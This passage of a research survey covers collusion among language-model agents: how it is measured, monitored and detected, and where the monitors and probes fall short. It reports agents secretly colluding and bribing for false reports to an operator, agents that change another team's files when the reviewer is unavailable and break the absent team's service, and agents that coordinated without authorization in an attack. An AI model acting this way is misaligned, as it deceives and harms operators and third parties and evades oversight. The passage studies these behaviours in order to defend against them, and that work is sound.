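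None of this is suspicious in itself. Hua and colleagues designed their workflow so that agents openly pay one another for help. A's secret bribe to C in the previous section also paid for help, but the help was a false report to the operator. Agents that form groups openly, as in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, compare skills and agree who should work with whom, and colluding agents might say much the same things. To tell collusion from legitimate cooperation, a detector needs some definition of what the operator wanted.

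### Collusion as a loss to the operator

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, test language-model agents on tasks where this definition is explicit. Each agent chooses an action, and a formula F gives the value of all the choices together, which the agents should jointly maximise. A coalition S of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ

where x_S is what the coalition chose, x_−S is what the others chose and Δ is a threshold above zero. In principle, x* is the best possible set of choices. In practice, it is what the agents choose under normal conditions.

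Suppose four agents divide up some tasks, and the lowest-cost assignment costs the operator 20, or 5 per agent. A and B privately agree to take easier tasks, which cuts their combined cost from 10 to 6. This leaves C and D with tasks that suit them badly, which raises their combined cost from 10 to 21. A and B save 4, but the operator's total cost rises by 7, to 27.

Agents may also be only partly disloyal. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight λ on the coalition's own goal and 1 − λ on the operator's. If A and B weigh their own costs against the total in this way, the cheapest assignment has a weighted cost of 20(1 − λ) + 10λ and the other has 27(1 − λ) + 6λ. They prefer the other assignment only if λ is above 7/11, or about 0.64.

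The definition has two gaps that matter for shared costs. If A and B save 4 and the costs of C and D rise by 4, the total stays at 20, so there is no loss to detect, although whoever pays for C and D would object. If A and B choose badly, the operator loses money even though they have no secret agreement.

A second measure, coalition advantage, is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. As in Nash regret, an agent's regret is the most it could have gained by switching alone. If members A and B could not have done better by switching, while outsiders C and D could each have saved 3 by taking another task, the coalition advantage is 3.

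This measure can detect a coalition that does not worsen the overall result. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour their own coalition while preserving the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, it usually had an advantage over the other agents, while the overall loss stayed close to normal. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful, so the researchers recommend monitoring agents that control shared resources more closely.

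Coalition advantage can also miss shifted costs. If A and B have taken all the easy tasks, C and D may have no better choice left. Their regret is then zero, even though they bear 11 more in costs than in the lowest-cost assignment. An operator would also need to compare each agent's cost with its cost in a normal run.

### Comparing talk with action

Nakamura and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They combined this score with the agents' choices to distinguish three kinds of collusion.

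| | Choices favour the coalition | Choices do not |
|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | direct collusion | attempted collusion, or collusion "on paper" |
| Messages look normal | hidden collusion | no sign of collusion |

A monitor that reads only the agents' messages would treat attempted collusion as successful and miss collusion that doesn't appear in the messages. A monitor that checks only the agents' choices would miss failed attempts, which may still be a warning sign. In one test, agents using the model Kimi K2 planned to collude but gained little, even when the researchers let them choose their tasks first. They did not take the better tasks that were available.

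The main experiment covered nineteen models. Agents discussed a list of software tickets, and each then chose one. A ticket's cost to an agent depended on how much effort the ticket required and how well it matched the agent's skills. Leaving aside a small correction and a penalty for overwork, a ticket with an effort of 2 cost 2.5 for an agent with a match of 0.8 and 20 for an agent with a match of 0.1. Agents knew only their own costs, so they had a good reason to talk.

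In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In the second condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. In the third, the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
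| Conversation score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The first column is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would rise by chance about a third of the time. In their own statistical test, the researchers found no reliable rise in coalition advantage across the models. The average change was 0.31 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19).

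The conversation score rose reliably, by 0.51 on average. But on the simplest of the three scales that went into this score, even a 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel, since two agents may coordinate more just because they have more opportunity to talk.

Nakamura and colleagues then increased the number of paired runs for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, from 10 to 50. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 with the private channel, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They describe this result as exploratory. They had picked the model because it showed a large effect in the first test, which makes an overestimate more likely. The effect tended to be smaller in larger models.

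Across the nineteen models, the rise in the conversation score was not significantly related to the rise in coalition advantage, so reading the agents' messages is a poor substitute for checking what they did.

### How reliable the judge and the remedies are

Nakamura and colleagues checked the judge against three people who rated 36 transcripts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put the transcripts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The judge scored 0.67 on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, and 0.37 and 0.42 on two questions about attempts to influence or manipulate other agents. If there were no ties, the judge and the people put about 83, 69 and 71 per cent of transcript pairs in the same order.

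The judge agreed with the consensus of two people about as well as the third person did, although 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a substantial difference. These figures measure how well the judge ranks conversations, so an operator cannot get a false-alarm rate or a miss rate from them.

In a small test, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition it found to all the agents. Over 40 paired runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even if it affected no one else. It would therefore also flag A and B for honestly choosing the cheapest division of work. The test included only agents told to collude, so it does not show how often the monitor would interrupt useful cooperation.

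A second remedy gave agents a reliable record for checking one another's claims. Agents accepted a false claim about another agent's availability in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it. Where agents share costs, an operator could do something similar by giving every agent access to verified bills.

### Finding groups in the agents' internal states

Agents' messages and choices may not show which of them belong to a coalition. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) looks for groups in the agents' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

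Berg and colleagues' method starts with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, two fair coins that always land the same way share one bit, while two independent coins share none. The method estimates the mutual information between every pair of agents' hidden states over many observations. These estimates become the weights of the links in a graph where each agent is a point. The method then divides the graph into two groups where the links between them are weakest.

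Suppose the link between A and B has a weight of 0.9, as does the link between C and D, and the four links across these pairs each have a weight of 0.1. To compare possible cuts, the method uses

cut / vol(X) + cut / vol(Y)

where "cut" is the total weight of the links between groups X and Y. The volume, vol, of a group is the sum of its members' link weights, with links inside the group counted once for each end. Each agent's links add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so a pair has a volume of 2.2.

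| Division | Weight cut | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| {A} and {B, C, D} | 1.1 | 1.33 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 2.0 | 1.82 |

The first division has the lowest score, so A and B form one candidate coalition and C and D the other. Dividing by volume makes the method less likely to cut off a single agent just because it has few strong links.

Twenty agents can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, too many to check one by one in routine monitoring. The method instead assigns each agent a number by computing an eigenvector of a matrix derived from the graph. Agents with positive numbers go into one group and those with negative numbers into the other. In the example, the numbers are proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1, which gives the same answer as the table. For larger graphs, the method only approximates the best cut. Applying it again within each group can reveal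 smaller coalitions.

The method returns groups even if there are no coalitions, so a user also has to check how clearly the groups are separated. Berg and colleagues divide the average link within groups by the average link between them. In the example, this ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A ratio near 1 means the graph has no clear boundary.

### Two tests of the spectral method

The first test used twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Over 20,000 rounds, the networks learned to match the actions of their group and their partner. In four of five runs, the first cut kept every group intact, and in the fifth it misplaced one agent. Further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups partway through training, average rewards soon returned to their old level, but the method detected the new groups in all five runs.

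Berg and colleagues also tested for false alarms. They trained twelve agents separately, teaching those in the same group to copy the same fixed rule. These agents behaved alike 98.4 per cent of the time without any contact. Methods that compared their behaviour falsely detected three coalitions, while the ratio for the hidden states was only 1.01.

This control worked only because each agent received different random inputs during the measurement. When the agents received the same inputs, their hidden states appeared to form three groups. That casts doubt on the main test, in which the members of each group received a common signal. The networks had no way to exchange messages, so the links between their hidden states probably came from these shared signals. The test shows that the method can find agents that receive common information, but not that it can distinguish them from agents that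 cooperate. An operator would face the same problem, because agents that share a bill often see the same prices.

In the second test, Berg and colleagues gave a single small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, descriptions of four people and treated the hidden states at the four names as if they belonged to four separate agents. When the text described two teams, the method found them in all five sets of 200 prompts. It also found them when the text described only who worked with whom. When stated team names conflicted with the described interactions, the method grouped people by team name every time.

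The ratios in these team tests ranged from about 1.08 to 1.19, far below the 9 in the example. The divisions were consistent, but they are evidence only of how one model represents a story. An operator that assigns agents to named teams might find only its own labels in the hidden states.

The method also requires access to the agents' internals, which an operator usually lacks when it rents a model from another company. And mutual information does not prove intent, since an approved coalition can share as much information as a secret one. Berg and colleagues suggest using the method to select groups for closer investigation.

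### Detecting a decision to collude

Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, on examples of colluding and honest agents. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

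In a card game where the messages revealed little, the best detector for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the messages, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. But the researchers had told the agents to collude in all these cases, and the probes worked only partly when agents colluded without instructions. In one such setting, agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the messages would not have helped much either.

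Mohsin and Rahman (2026) explain in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that in earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' type of probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
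| New probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe with the instruction removed from the input | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents trained to collude, with no instruction at all | 0.995 |

The perfect score in the second row is misleading because the refusers' input included a note that they had declined, and the probe mostly detected this note. The fourth row is better evidence that hidden states contain information about the decision itself, because all the agents started with the same prompt and chose whether to join. The high score in the last row is encouraging for detecting goals that no prompt mentions, though the probes may have detected some other effect of the training.

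The free-choice probe is still too weak to use as an alarm on its own. When its threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of honest groups, it catches 45 per cent of attempts. If one group in a thousand colludes, an operator checking 1,000 groups can expect about 10 false alarms and 0.45 correct ones, so only about 4 per cent of alarms are real.

The timing of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. A rule that used only the committee's votes scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. An alarm after the vote may be too late for an operator that wants to stop a group from shifting costs. Text monitors did little better before the vote. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's choice, and the best detector based on the agents' public positions caught only 5 per cent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

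### Cooperation that nobody approved

Agents can also form partnerships that break the operator's rules without aiming to harm the operator. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies two agents with separate coding tasks and no shared reward. One sometimes needs a change to a file that the other controls, and a reviewer is supposed to approve such changes. The researchers made the reviewer unavailable and counted how often the second agent made the change anyway, which they call a favour.

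The tests covered four models from different companies. At least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of runs on small artificial projects and in 95 per cent of runs on tasks from real software projects. In some of the artificial tasks, the obvious change would break a service that belonged to an absent team. On these tasks, 43.7 per cent of favours harmed that team, although a safe alternative always existed. The rate was below 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25 and 75 per cent for the other three models.

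Choudhury and colleagues then tried several rules with one of the models, GPT-6-Luna.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Tasks completed by the agent that needed help |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 61% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 20% |
| Do only your own task | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the agent that could help was more effective than restricting the one that needed help. But with no reviewer available, each prevented favour left a task unfinished. Feedback on what earlier changes had broken was less disruptive. In a separate test using only traps, it reduced the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent. The share of tasks with a favour rose from 77.5 to 87 per cent.

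The agents usually discussed these partnerships in a channel that the researchers could read, so they were not hidden the way a secret bribe is. The partnerships still placed costs on a third party, so an operator may need to look for harm to absent agents as well as signs of secrecy.

### The evidence on hidden cost sharing

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated without authorization, but they were not sharing costs, because they were not dividing a bill or moving costs onto others.

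None of these studies found a hidden coalition that agents had formed on their own to share or shift costs. Nakamura and colleagues' ticket experiment comes closest, since each task had a cost and a pair with a private channel could leave the expensive tasks to others. But the researchers chose the pair and created the channel, and the average gain without instructions was too small to distinguish from zero. The costs were also only part of a score. Agents had no bill to pay and could not secretly pay each other or misreport their values to a cost-sharing rule, so the experiment did not test the agreements described in the previous section.
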